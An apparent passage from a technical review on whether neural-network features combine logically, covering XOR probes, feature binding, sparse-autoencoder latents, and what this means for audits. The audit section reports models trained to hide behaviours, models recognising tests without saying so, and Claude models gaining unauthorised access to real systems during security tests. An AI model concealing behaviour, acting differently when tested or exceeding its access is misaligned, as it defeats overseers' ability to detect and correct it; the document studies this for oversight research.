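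These proofs also treat every feature as either present or absent, so they do not cover the borderline cases in which people depart from logic. With graded scores, the neuron that computes *a* + *b* − 1 lets a high score on one feature make up for a low score on the other, like the earlier neuron that adds redness and squareness. Its output never exceeds the lower score, so it can't overextend if the parts and the whole have the same cut-off. But with cut-offs of 0.7 for the parts and 0.5 for the whole, it accepts an item that scores 1 on one part and 0.6 on the other, even though the item fails the second part's cut-off.

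### Why can probes find XORs?

XOR means "exactly one of the two", and no weighted sum of two features with a cut-off can compute it. Each feature alone would have to exceed the cut-off, and then both together would exceed it too. A linear probe given only the two features is therefore right for at most three of the four possible cases, or 75% if the cases are equally common.

In 2024 Sam Marks reported much better results in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. Marks gave the language model LLaMA-2-13B statements about the locations of cities. Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained the word "not". Linear probes could detect almost perfectly whether a statement had exactly one of two properties, beginning with "Alice:" or containing "not". A model has no obvious use for this information.

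If models represented the XOR of every set of features, they would have exponentially more features than researchers had assumed, and probes would be less reliable. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for true statements using only sentences without "not". In those sentences, "true" and "true XOR contains not" always give the same answer, but they give opposite answers in sentences with "not". Marks found that a truth probe trained on statements beginning with "Alice" worked well on statements beginning with "Bob", but one trained on sentences without "not" worked less well on sentences with it.

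One explanation is that XOR becomes easy to read once a layer contains AND:

A XOR B = A + B − 2 × (A AND B)

When both features are present, this gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND readable, and suggest this could explain Marks's result. But when Marks shuffled LLaMA's weights, the probe no longer did better than 75%, so random weights alone probably don't explain the result in that model.

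One commenter proposed that the model writes each feature slightly differently when the other feature is present, perhaps because both rely on some of the same attention heads. Any consistent difference would let a probe detect the XOR, even if the model never used it. Another commenter suggested that early layers compute many combinations of features in case later layers use them. Either explanation could be true, and Marks's experiments don't show which.

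The effect also seems far from universal. Another commenter looked for the XOR of "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews in a different model. Probes for the separate features scored above 90%, but the XOR probe never exceeded 75%. In the small model Pythia-70m, the XOR probe beat 75% only in the last layer and at one stage of training. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) also found limits to linear probes in Pythia models. On a task about whether two words agreed, a probe that multiplied two weighted sums scored 17 to 20 percentage points higher than a linear one on a standard measure of accuracy.

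If XORs are sometimes readable, we also need to explain why ordinary probes often work on new data. In Marks's data, the XOR varied much less than the basic features, so a probe would rely on it less. Newgas found that reading an XOR from the four groups of neurons takes much larger weights than reading a single input. Researchers usually penalise large weights when they train probes, which favours the basic features.

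A readable XOR shows that two features interact non-additively, but the network may not use the XOR. Hänni and colleagues give the same warning about the features that sparse autoencoders find, because a network may contain many readable combinations that its later layers ignore.

### Which feature belongs to which object?

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a duck sitting on a capybara and a capybara sitting on a duck. Both scenes contain the same animals, so a sum of the duck and capybara features leaves out which one is on top. The earlier example of the red square and the blue circle has the same problem. According to *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024), researchers had already described this problem in 1987, when they considered how neurons could represent two points on a plane without mixing up their coordinates.

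The formula "red AND square", applied to a whole picture, means only that something is red and something is square. A formula has to refer to objects as well as features to express that one thing is both. Superposition doesn't cause this problem, which remains even if every concept has its own neuron. A convolutional network can partly avoid it by applying the formula at each position separately.

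A network could also give each feature a different direction for each role. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a scheme that transforms a vector with one matrix if it comes first in a pair and with another if it comes second. "Duck on top" and "duck underneath" then have different directions, so "duck on top AND capybara underneath" is an ordinary Boolean formula. Some evidence suggests that language models use roles in a similar way. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that linear probes can identify a sentence's subject, verb and object from a single vector, and shows how to construct such probes from a theory that pairs each word with its role.

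The disadvantage is that one concept now has several directions, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. A researcher who finds one of them might label it "duck" without noticing that it only covers ducks on top. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of a model with one direction for toxic content in the current word and another for toxic content in the previous word. A probe might detect the second while the first has more effect on what the model writes next.

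Other schemes give every pair of features its own direction, so 1,000 concepts could have up to a million directions for ordered pairs. Some pairs may then be too rare for researchers to discover. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that "inspiring architecture" might be one of these, even though "inspiring" and "architecture" are both common.

Concept labels fail more completely if the network uses tags, which are similar vectors given to words that belong together. Wattenberg and Viégas describe research by Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, who found that language models do this in a small part of the activation space. A tag's direction may be arbitrary in each text, because it only matters whether two tags match. No concept label would fit such a direction. A formula over the concepts in a text also can't express that two words have the same tag, because that is a relation between words.

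### What fails, and where

Superposition therefore causes only some of the failures of logical description, and they occur at different levels.

| Description | Level | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A short formula for a neuron | Neuron | Feature directions don't line up with neurons, or many neurons share a computation |
| A fixed cut-off for a feature | Direction | Features with overlapping directions occur together |
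| AND, OR and NOT over features | Layer | Too many features are present for the layer's width, or the features are graded |
| A formula over concepts in the whole input | Network | The answer depends on which object has which feature |

Newgas's networks learned Boolean structure despite superposition, so superposition does not eliminate it at every level. It is less clear how much of this structure exists in large models. The proofs concern features that are rare and either present or absent, and Hänni and colleagues acknowledge that many real features may be neither rare nor binary.

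Elhage and colleagues suggest that a trained network noisily simulates a much larger one, in which each feature has its own neuron and features don't interfere with each other. If so, logical formulas should describe the larger network's neurons better than the real network's. Superposition explains why a network's rules are hard to see, but it doesn't determine whether those rules are logical, because the larger network could still combine features by similarity to a prototype.

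## Do sparse autoencoder features add up when concepts are combined?

If a trained network simulates a larger one with one neuron per feature, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those neurons. Researchers often read an SAE's active latents as a list of the concepts in the input. If so, the list for "yellow shovel" should contain everything on the list for "shovel", plus something for yellow.

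Latents could also add up in other ways. The network's activations might be a weighted sum of the latents' directions, or the effect of several latents on the model's output might be the sum of their separate effects. Latents can add up in one way but not another, so a claim that they "compose" is unclear unless we know which way the researchers tested.

### Do the latents for "shovel" stay active in "yellow shovel"?

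Bolik and colleagues put nouns into sentences such as "This is a shovel" and then inserted up to five adjectives, mostly describing colour, size or condition. They built 200 such sequences and recorded which latents were active at the noun each time. If latents behave like a list of concepts, the set active for a phrase should be roughly the union of the sets for the noun and the adjective.

AND takes the intersection of two sets of things but the union of their properties, so it makes sense to test for a union. There are fewer yellow shovels than shovels, but each one has all the properties of a shovel and is also yellow.

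Bolik and colleagues measured how much of the noun's list disappeared:

lost-latent rate = (latents active for the noun alone but not in the phrase) ÷ (latents active for the noun alone)

If "shovel" activates 100 latents by itself and 60 of them are still active in "yellow shovel", the rate is 40%. The measured rates were typically between 20% and 60%, in models with up to 27 billion parameters. The first adjective usually made the largest difference, and going from one adjective to five raised the rate by about 20 percentage points. The rate also tended to rise with depth, and in the deeper layers a single adjective switched off about half of the noun's latents.

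SAEs can follow the union rule under ideal conditions. Bolik and colleagues created artificial activations by adding up known feature directions and trained SAEs on them. They then compared the latents for each pair of features with the union of the latents for each feature alone. The overlap was typically between 0.8 and 1 in a space of 50 dimensions with up to 100 features, and it was also high with 5,000 features in 1,000 dimensions if the SAE had enough latents. But these activations were sums by construction, and the features occurred independently. The toy models therefore show that an SAE can preserve the union if the network adds features, but they don't show that a language model represents "yellow shovel" by adding yellow to shovel.

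TopK SAEs can't follow the union rule because they allow only a fixed number of latents to be active at once, so each new latent has to replace an old one. If the limit is 32 and "yellow" brings in eight new latents, at least eight of the latents for "shovel" must switch off, a loss of 25%. Bolik and colleagues point out this limitation, which affects their results for the small model GPT-2. Their other SAEs have no fixed limit but also lost latents.

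The lost-latent rate also counts a latent that falls from barely active to inactive as much as one that falls from strongly active to inactive. Many weak activations have little to do with a latent's label, so losing 40% of the active latents may not mean losing 40% of what the network represents about shovels.

### Where the missing latents went

Bolik and colleagues applied each layer's SAE to the activations of earlier layers to see whether the lost latents had been active there. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, about 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers had been active earlier, usually at the noun. The figure was roughly 40% throughout Llama 3.1 and about 80% in Mistral. So the network often represents a property of the noun at first and then stops representing it in the same way. This interpretation assumes that a latent's direction means the same thing in earlier layers, which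 may not be true.

They also checked whether something was actively suppressing these latents. Before an SAE sets small and negative values to zero, each latent has a raw score for how well the activations match it. A strongly negative score means the activations point away from the latent's direction. In the smallest Gemma model, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active earlier scored near zero at the noun and few scored strongly negative, so their directions had mostly faded. Mistral was the main exception, where nearly all of these latents scored strongly negative.

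One possible cause is interference, which might push the reading for an existing latent below its threshold. To test this, Bolik and colleagues added up to 2,000 randomly chosen latent directions to a noun's activations, scaled so that the addition was as large as the original. In some early and middle layers of the Gemma models, this switched off about as many latents as real adjectives did, but it did not reproduce the rise in losses towards the later layers. They conclude that interference probably contributes but can't explain all the losses. The simulation is only approximate, because an adjective doesn't add hundreds of random directions.

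Another possible cause is that latents respond to context even when the meaning stays the same. Adding an adjective changes the text before the noun and moves the noun later. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, altered 1,000 prompts in ways that should not matter, such as by adding an irrelevant sentence or putting the request in a different format. They always measured the latents at the same part of the original request. In all 27 SAEs they tested, changes to the context caused larger recurring shifts in the latents than small edits to punctuation or wording did.

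Mei and Ma picked out latents that shifted consistently on one set of variants. These latents shifted in the same direction on 95% of new variants, compared with 76% for latents chosen at random from the same pool. Some of the losses after "yellow" might therefore have occurred after any extra word. The two experiments used different measures, so we can't subtract one effect from the other. A better control would put words that don't describe "shovel" in front of it and compare the losses with those caused by adjectives.

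### Feature splitting and absorption

The SAE itself may also be responsible. In feature splitting, a general latent in a small SAE is replaced by several specific latents in a larger one. In absorption, the general latent remains but doesn't activate on some of its examples, because a more specific latent's direction already includes the general feature.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) explains these effects with three features, "pet", "dog" and "cat". Suppose the network represents a dog by adding the "pet" and "dog" directions, and a cat by adding the "pet" and "cat" directions.

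- If the SAE has only one latent to spare, its direction will be mostly "pet", with a little of "dog" and "cat", and it will be active for all the pets.
- If it has two, the best choices are "pet + dog" and "pet + cat". Each animal then needs only one latent, but no latent is active for both.
- If it has three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately.

Training encourages an SAE to use few latents for each input. This favours a single "pet + dog" latent over separate latents for "pet" and "dog", even if the network itself keeps the two features separate.

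Peng and colleagues found this pattern in SAEs of different sizes. The table shows how often the most general latent for the initial letter "a" was active on inputs beginning with particular pairs of letters.

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle-sized SAE, other latents responded to "ab", "ap" and "as", and their directions included part of the direction for "a". The general latent therefore missed most of these inputs, even though the activations still contained the information. The largest SAE again had a general latent for "a", as well as the specific ones. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents per input as the largest, the dip at the middle size disappeared. This suggests the splitting came mainly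 from too strict a limit on the number of active latents.

The same thing could happen with "yellow shovel" if an SAE has a latent for brightly coloured tools. That latent might activate instead of the general one for tools. The general latent would then count as lost, although the network would still represent the shovel as a tool.

Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption explains most of their losses. The Gemma SAEs are Matryoshka SAEs, whose training encourages general latents to stay active alongside specific ones. If absorption were the main cause, these SAEs should have shown a different pattern of losses from the others, but the patterns were broadly similar. This is only moderate evidence. The Matryoshka SAEs all came from Gemma models and the others all came from different models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of SAE type from that of the language model. Matryoshka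 training also reduces absorption without eliminating it. A cleaner test would train both types on the same layer of the same model.

### Are latents atomic?

If latents can split and absorb each other, they may not be the basic units of the network's representation. Previous research also found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different latents when they start from different random values, so an SAE's latents are unlikely to be the set of concepts the network itself uses.

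Peng and colleagues argue that basic units may still exist, and that different SAEs recover different parts of the full set. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few features, and they prove that if those features occur in enough combinations, no other dictionary can describe the activations as efficiently. A smaller dictionary could be equally accurate only if the maximum number of features it used per input at least doubled.

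They give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. This person could save a word by calling the whole scene a "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree in a field, the person would then have to say something like "nosidewalk sidewalktree", which is no shorter than using separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk". The combined word becomes less useful the more often trees and sidewalks occur apart.

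The theory predicts that larger SAEs should keep the most common features found by smaller ones and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this by training SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAE had a close match in every larger SAE. When they trained SAEs on different sets of texts, 26% to 59% of the directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that doesn't require sparsity.

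So latents are probably more stable than critics of SAEs suggest. But a match required a cosine similarity of only 0.7, and about 30% of the directions had no match in at least one larger SAE. The results also come from embedding models, not the internal layers where latents for nouns disappeared. Peng and colleagues also broke down the latents of small SAEs into atoms, using the latents of their largest SAE as stand-ins for the atoms. They found, for instance, that a small SAE's latent for "transform" mixed the general word with electrical transformers and the Transformers films. This shows that some latents are mixtures, but not that the latents of the largest SAE are atomic.

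An atomic feature in this sense can still stand for a complicated concept. The largest SAE had a latent for hash browns as well as more general ones for potatoes and food. A network could also have an atomic feature for pet fish, if pet fish occurred in enough contexts. Finding atomic features therefore wouldn't show whether the network builds its concept of a pet fish from its concepts of pets and fish.

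### Adding products to the reconstruction

An ordinary SAE assumes that the activations are a sum. If *zᵢ* is the activation of latent *i*, *dᵢ* is its direction, and *b* is a constant, the reconstruction is:

activations ≈ *b* + Σ *zᵢdᵢ*

Adding "star" to "coffee" can then only give a mixture of the two directions. If the word "Starbucks" produces activations outside that mixture, the SAE needs a separate latent for it. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, instead allowed latents to interact by adding their products:

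activations ≈ *b* + Σ *zᵢaᵢ* + *λ*₂ Σ *zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ* + *λ*₃ Σ *zᵢzⱼzₖcᵢⱼₖ*

Here *aᵢ* is the direction of a single latent, *bᵢⱼ* is a direction for a pair, and *cᵢⱼₖ* is a direction for a group of three. The SAE learns the numbers *λ*₂ and *λ*₃, which control how much the pairs and groups of three contribute. If "star" has an activation of 2 and "coffee" has 3, their product adds six times the direction for the pair. If either is inactive, the pair adds nothing.

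With 16,384 latents there are about 134 million pairs, too many to give each its own direction. PolySAE therefore builds all the pair directions from a small shared set, typically 64, which makes an SAE for GPT-2 only about 3% larger.

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with ordinary SAEs in four language models, using three types of SAE for each. They chose the single latent that best distinguished two classes of text, such as positive and negative product reviews, and scored how well it classified new texts. On a scale from 0 to 100, PolySAE's latents scored about 8 points higher on average. The gains were largest in GPT-2 (11 to 12 points) and smallest in Gemma 2, the largest model (1 to 5 points).

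Better classification by single latents doesn't show that the activations contain products. If they did, PolySAE should have reconstructed them more accurately, but its error was higher than the ordinary SAE's in seven of the 12 comparisons and lower in only three. The differences were small, and Koromilas and colleagues describe the errors as comparable. Products may have helped training find cleaner latents even if the network doesn't use products to represent text. The formula also includes the square of each latent's activation, so some of the benefit might come from the squares rather than from combining different latents.

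Still, some of the interactions look like combinations of concepts. A latent for "star" and one for "coffee" and "tea" interacted on the word "Starbucks", and latents for "surgery" and for transgender topics interacted on a mention of gender reassignment surgery. Koromilas and colleagues used a language model to rate how well 70,000 of the stronger pairs matched a concept that combined the two parts, and 12% scored above 0.9.

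They also checked whether the interactions simply reflect how often two latents are active together. The correlation between an interaction's strength and the pair's frequency was only 0.06. For an ordinary SAE, they measured how strongly the activations of two latents varied together, and this had a correlation of 0.82 with frequency. Two latents that are often active together will almost inevitably vary together, so the contrast with PolySAE is less impressive than it looks. The 0.06 does rule out that PolySAE's interactions merely reflect the frequencies. But meaningless interactions could also have a correlation near zero, so the ratings are better evidence that some of the interactions are meaningful.

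Koromilas and colleagues argue that a linear SAE can't distinguish "Starbucks" from "star" and "coffee" occurring together by chance. The product of the two latents' activations can't distinguish them either if those activations are the same in both cases. It adds a new direction for the combination whenever both latents are active, which is useful only if "star" and "coffee" are rarely active at the same word for reasons other than "Starbucks".

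Multiplying latent activations, like the product rule in fuzzy logic, matches AND when every latent is 0 or 1. With graded activations, a high value on one latent can compensate for a low value on another, since 1 × 0.36 gives the same result as 0.6 × 0.6. So even clear evidence that features combine by multiplication would not by itself favour logic over compensation.

Koromilas and colleagues also used the latents to influence what GPT-2 writes. When they added PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil", the model completed a sentence about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL", while an ordinary SAE's directions led to "Trans Mountain pipeline". PolySAE did better for 21 of the 27 concepts tested. But the researchers added only the two single directions and left out the direction for the pair, so the result shows that PolySAE learned more useful single latents and that a plain sum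 can be enough to evoke a combined concept.

Plain sums also worked in a small test with images. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, decided in advance which latents would stand for which concepts, such as "blond hair" or "on horseback". They trained an SAE on about 1,500 prompts for an image generator, then changed a character's hair to blond in scenes that tested a combination missing from the training prompts, blond hair with blue eyes. The hair changed correctly in every image they inspected (more than 50), though other details sometimes changed too. They warn that hair colour may be an easy case. Like "red square", it combines properties that can vary independently. The SAE also follows the union rule here only because they designed it to.

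### Do the effects of latents add up?

Even if activations are exactly a sum of latents, two latents could have a joint effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects, because the layers that follow are not linear. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) tested this by removing latents and measuring the change in the model's output. In one task, the output measured was how strongly the model preferred the correct form of a verb, such as "are" rather than "is".

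For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one layer and position. They removed subsets of these from the activations, left everything else unchanged, and let the model continue. There are 65,536 possible subsets, so they sampled 384. They used 256 to estimate each latent's effect and the other 128 to test whether the sum of those effects predicted the output.

Their additivity residual is the share of the variation in the output that no sum of single effects can explain:

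additivity residual = (mean squared error of the best sum) ÷ (variance of the output)

The residual is 0 if a sum predicts the output perfectly. The next table shows it for two latents, assuming all four combinations are equally common.

| Latents kept | Additive output | Stronger together | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 3 | 1 |
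| **Additivity residual** | **0** | **0.05** | **0.33** |

In the middle case, keeping both latents has an effect of 3, which is 50% more than the sum of their separate effects. Yet the residual is only 0.05, because the best-fitting sum assigns each latent its average effect of 1.5 and so accounts for most of the variation. Latents' separate effects therefore may not predict their joint effect, even when the residual is small. The residual also doesn't show which rule combines the latents, since AND and OR both give 0.33.

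Ma and colleagues tested three models, Gemma 3, Mistral and Llama 3.1, on six tasks each. In the main layers they studied, the typical residual ranged from about 0.02 to 0.08, so a sum typically explained at least 92% of the variation. They measured how well sums ordered the combinations using the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, which they call rank fidelity. It averaged 0.978. Adding an effect for every pair of latents raised the average to 0.996 and improved the ranking in all 18 cases. Replacing the pairs with the same number of randomly chosen groups of three worked less well, so the improvement did not come only from having extra numbers to adjust.

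These residuals are well below the 0.33 that an exact AND of two latents would produce, or the 0.57 for an exact AND of three. The model's preference for a verb, for instance, seems to depend mostly on a sum of contributions from many latents, in which a strong latent can make up for a weak one. But Ma and colleagues chose the 16 latents because they were the most active for each prompt, not because they represented the parts of a combined concept. A strict AND between two particular latents could go undetected if the other 14 had larger effects.

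SAE latents usually have more nearly additive effects than arbitrary directions do, though sometimes only slightly. Ma and colleagues tested whether sums work as well for other ways of dividing up the activations by replacing the 16 contributions with random mixtures that had the same total and covered the same directions. The latents had a lower typical residual in all 18 cases. For verb agreement in Mistral, it was 0.02 for the latents and 0.12 for the mixtures. In some other cases the difference was tiny, such as 0.0646 against 0.0656 when Mistral had to compare numbers.

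Additivity depends partly on how large the change is and where in the network it is made. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each latent's contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine cases. We would expect this, because most smooth functions are nearly linear over a small enough range. Residuals were also usually higher in earlier layers, which are followed by more of the network's computation. In Llama, for example, the residual for recalling facts was 0.28 in an early layer and 0.09 in a late one.

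Sums did much worse in an experiment on steering, in which researchers add directions to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Ma and colleagues took 16 directions that earlier work had found to improve Llama's answers to difficult exam questions, and tried 1,024 combinations of them on 1,400 questions. Sums alone had a rank fidelity of 0.587 and a residual of 0.64. Including pairs raised the rank fidelity to 0.779 and lowered the residual to 0.39.

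This experiment differs from the others in three ways that could make the effects less additive. Ma and colleagues added directions instead of removing existing contributions. They added each direction to a different layer, so a change in one layer could alter how later layers responded to the directions added there. They also measured accuracy, which changes only when one answer overtakes another. A direction that moves the right answer closer to first place may not change accuracy until a second direction moves it the rest of the way. The lower score therefore doesn't show that latents interact more strongly in steering than in ordinary processing.

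Pairs improved the predictions for ten of the 14 subjects but made them worse for law, where rank fidelity fell from 0.51 to 0.42. Each subject had only 100 questions, so some of the estimated pair effects may have been noise.

### How the union can fail while the sums succeed

Latents can disappear even when their effects are additive. Suppose a network represents an apple as "fruit + apple" and a rotten apple as "fruit + apple + rotten". The SAE has latents for "fruit" and "apple", plus a latent for "rotten fruit" whose direction is "fruit + rotten".

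For a plain apple, the SAE activates "fruit" and "apple". For a rotten apple, the network adds "rotten" to the activations it had before, but the SAE can use two latents instead of three by activating "apple" and "rotten fruit". The "fruit" latent has switched off, so the lost-latent rate is 50%. The two active latents still add up exactly to the network's activations, without a product term. If the model's output is a weighted sum of the activations, the effects of removing the latents also add up exactly.

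Conversely, the union rule could hold even if the effects did not add up. For example, all the latents for a noun could stay active while a later neuron responded only when two of them were present together. An SAE's reconstruction error is also a poor guide to additivity. Across six SAEs for the same layer of a Gemma model, Ma and colleagues found that this error had almost no relation, or a slightly negative one, to how often sums wrongly predicted whether removing latents would raise or lower the output.

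A lost latent is not yet evidence that the network combines concepts like prototypes, because Boolean composition is about which things belong to a category. A network could stop using half of its latents for "shovel" and still recognize all yellow shovels, and nothing else, as both yellow and shovels. Bolik and colleagues measured how the description of a shovel changed, but did not test whether the model still classified it as a shovel.

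Hampton's composite prototype model allows a combination to lose attributes, as pet fish lose the lungs of typical pets, but it also predicts which ones. A yellow shovel should keep nearly all the important attributes of a shovel, because being yellow conflicts with none of them. Losing half of the latents after adding one compatible adjective is therefore as unexpected under this model as under a union rule, unless the lost latents represent minor attributes.

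Typicality doesn't provide the missing evidence either. In all eight models that Bolik and colleagues tested, the overlap between sets of latents was barely related to human typicality ratings. It was more closely related to the similarity between the models' own activations. This fits the possibility that sets of latents reflect how a model organises its activations, which need not match a list of properties or a human prototype.

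A better test would use adjectives that cancel particular properties, such as "rotten", which cancels an apple's crispness. If the network combines concepts as in the composite prototype model, "rotten" should weaken the latents for crispness more than those for fruit, while "yellow" should affect neither. Researchers would need to record how strongly each latent responds, repeat the test with SAEs of different sizes and sparsity levels, and check that an irrelevant word before "apple" doesn't have the same effect. They could then restore the direction for crispness and see whether the network again describes the rotten apple as crisp.

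## What would non-classical composition mean for audits that rely on concept labels?

Auditors of a language model look for behaviour or aims that its developer didn't intend. Some read only the model's outputs, while others also use labelled neurons or latents to infer what the model was representing at a given moment. Their questions often combine two concepts, such as whether the model flatters people who ask for medical advice. If features don't combine like sets, labels that work well for each concept separately can still mislead an auditor about the combination.

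### From activations to a finding

In an audit of this kind, the auditor first runs a large collection of texts through the model and records how strongly each neuron or latent responds. There are far too many neurons and latents to label by hand, so another language model usually writes the labels. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-2 XL, an early language model. OpenAI used 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). For each neuron, GPT-4 received the five excerpts that activated it most and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.

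GPT-4 derived a concept from strong activations, whereas the auditor does the reverse and concludes from an activation on a new text that the concept is present. This is only safe if the label also holds for weaker activations and for texts that contain other concepts, and five top excerpts provide little evidence of either.

### What audits have found

*AuditBench* (2026) measured how much different sets of tools help an AI agent audit language models. Each of its 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation, and doesn't disclose it when asked. Tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that needed only the model's outputs. The most effective of these used other models to generate a wide range of prompts. The comparison is fair because the hidden behaviours were known in advance, but behaviours that researchers train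 in deliberately may differ from those that arise by accident.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with a method that replaces separate labels with whole sentences. One language model describes an activation, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Agents with this tool did better than the alternatives at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. In Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool also revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

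A sentence can describe a combination directly, so the auditor doesn't have to join two labels with AND. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings in other ways, such as by changing the prompts.

Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, reports a percentage based on similar evidence. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced something it chose to do. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

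This score depends on a combined concept that AND is too weak to express. A model could recognise a test and also make an important choice without the first affecting the second. As with the duck and the capybara, the relation between the parts matters as well as their presence. A score from 2 to 5 can also mean either that the evidence of awareness was weak or that the model was aware but its awareness had no visible connection to its actions. The remaining 57% of transcripts could therefore include many in which the model recognised the test. cheema objects that the card leaves unclear how common this awareness is and gives almost no estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour.

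Such evidence matters for larger claims about safety. The *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) argues, partly from an alignment assessment, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have severe misalignment that the company hasn't noticed. It lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested may be more common than Anthropic believes. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026) cites that report for the conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low.

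Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test any features themselves. Their review still shows that an argument from absence needs a good estimate of how often the methods miss something that is there.

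Developers are also changing what they use interpretability for. Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at breaking models down completely into interpretable components, but now concentrates on work that can help with safety soon (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team made a similar change (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). An incomplete set of labels is less of a problem if nobody is trying to describe the whole model. But Lindsey expects models' outputs and written reasoning to become less informative as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which would make internal evidence more important.

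Lindsey's team also helps investigate real incidents, and these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. How bad its behaviour was depends heavily on the combination of recognising that a system was real and continuing anyway.

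### How accurate are the labels?

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They chose these labels at random from the 1,700 that scored highest, out of about 300,000, on a measure GPT-4 had helped to calculate. They treated each label as describing a set of strings and checked whether the neuron was active on those strings and no others.

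On average, a neuron responded to 64% of the test strings that fitted its label, and only 50% of the strings that activated it fitted the label. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday" but was active in a sentence about Philadelphia. An auditor who used it to find mentions of weekdays would miss some and flag unrelated text.

The labels with higher GPT-4 scores did no better in these tests (r = −0.1). Huang and colleagues explain how this can happen with a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". The score came from five excerpts that activated the neuron strongly and five random ones. If one excerpt in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random excerpts does is only about 0.5%, so the score will almost never reflect the mistake. The same scoring method would also miss a label that fails only in a rare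 combination.

Using several neurons with similar labels helped, but mostly for reasons unrelated to the labels. Huang and colleagues fitted linear probes to groups of 16 neurons and scored them on a measure that balances false positives and false negatives. Probes on neurons with matching labels scored 0.73, and probes on randomly chosen neurons scored 0.69.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the labelled neurons. Suppose a neuron represents the year in "The year after 2023 is". Replacing its activation with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is" should then make the model answer 2001. They ran tests like this on groups of neurons. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had no more effect than random ones. Neurons chosen because their activations followed the concept had much more effect, but it took hundreds of them, and no single neuron changed the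 model's behaviour in any task. So the model did use these concepts, but the labels were a poor guide to which neurons it used for them.

Some of the difficulty comes from the labels' vague wording. Over 30% of the GPT-4 labels contain the phrase "related to". The label "mentions of pizza and related food items" might or might not include pasta, and "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether a question mark counts. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better for writing explanations.

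Combining two labels makes an audit harder to interpret, because annotators have to decide which texts fit the combination. Hampton's participants accepted some activities as "sports which are games" that they didn't accept as sports. Annotators may likewise accept texts as "medical advice which is flattery" that they wouldn't call flattery. A detector that correctly required both concepts would then seem to miss cases. Auditors can check for this by asking separate groups of annotators about each concept and about the combination.

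GPT-2 XL is an old model, and latents are usually easier to label than neurons. But Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe two large studies in which latents did poorly as detectors. One used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a name belonged to a basketball player. Classifiers that used latents did no better than those that used the model's activations, even when examples were scarce or some were mislabelled. In the other study, which covered 500 concepts, four simpler methods beat the latents, including asking a language model whether the concept was present. Peng and colleagues point out that an SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the activations, but they also cite more recent studies with better results for latents. The two large studies tested one concept at a time, so they don't show how latents perform on combinations.

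### Two good detectors can make a bad one

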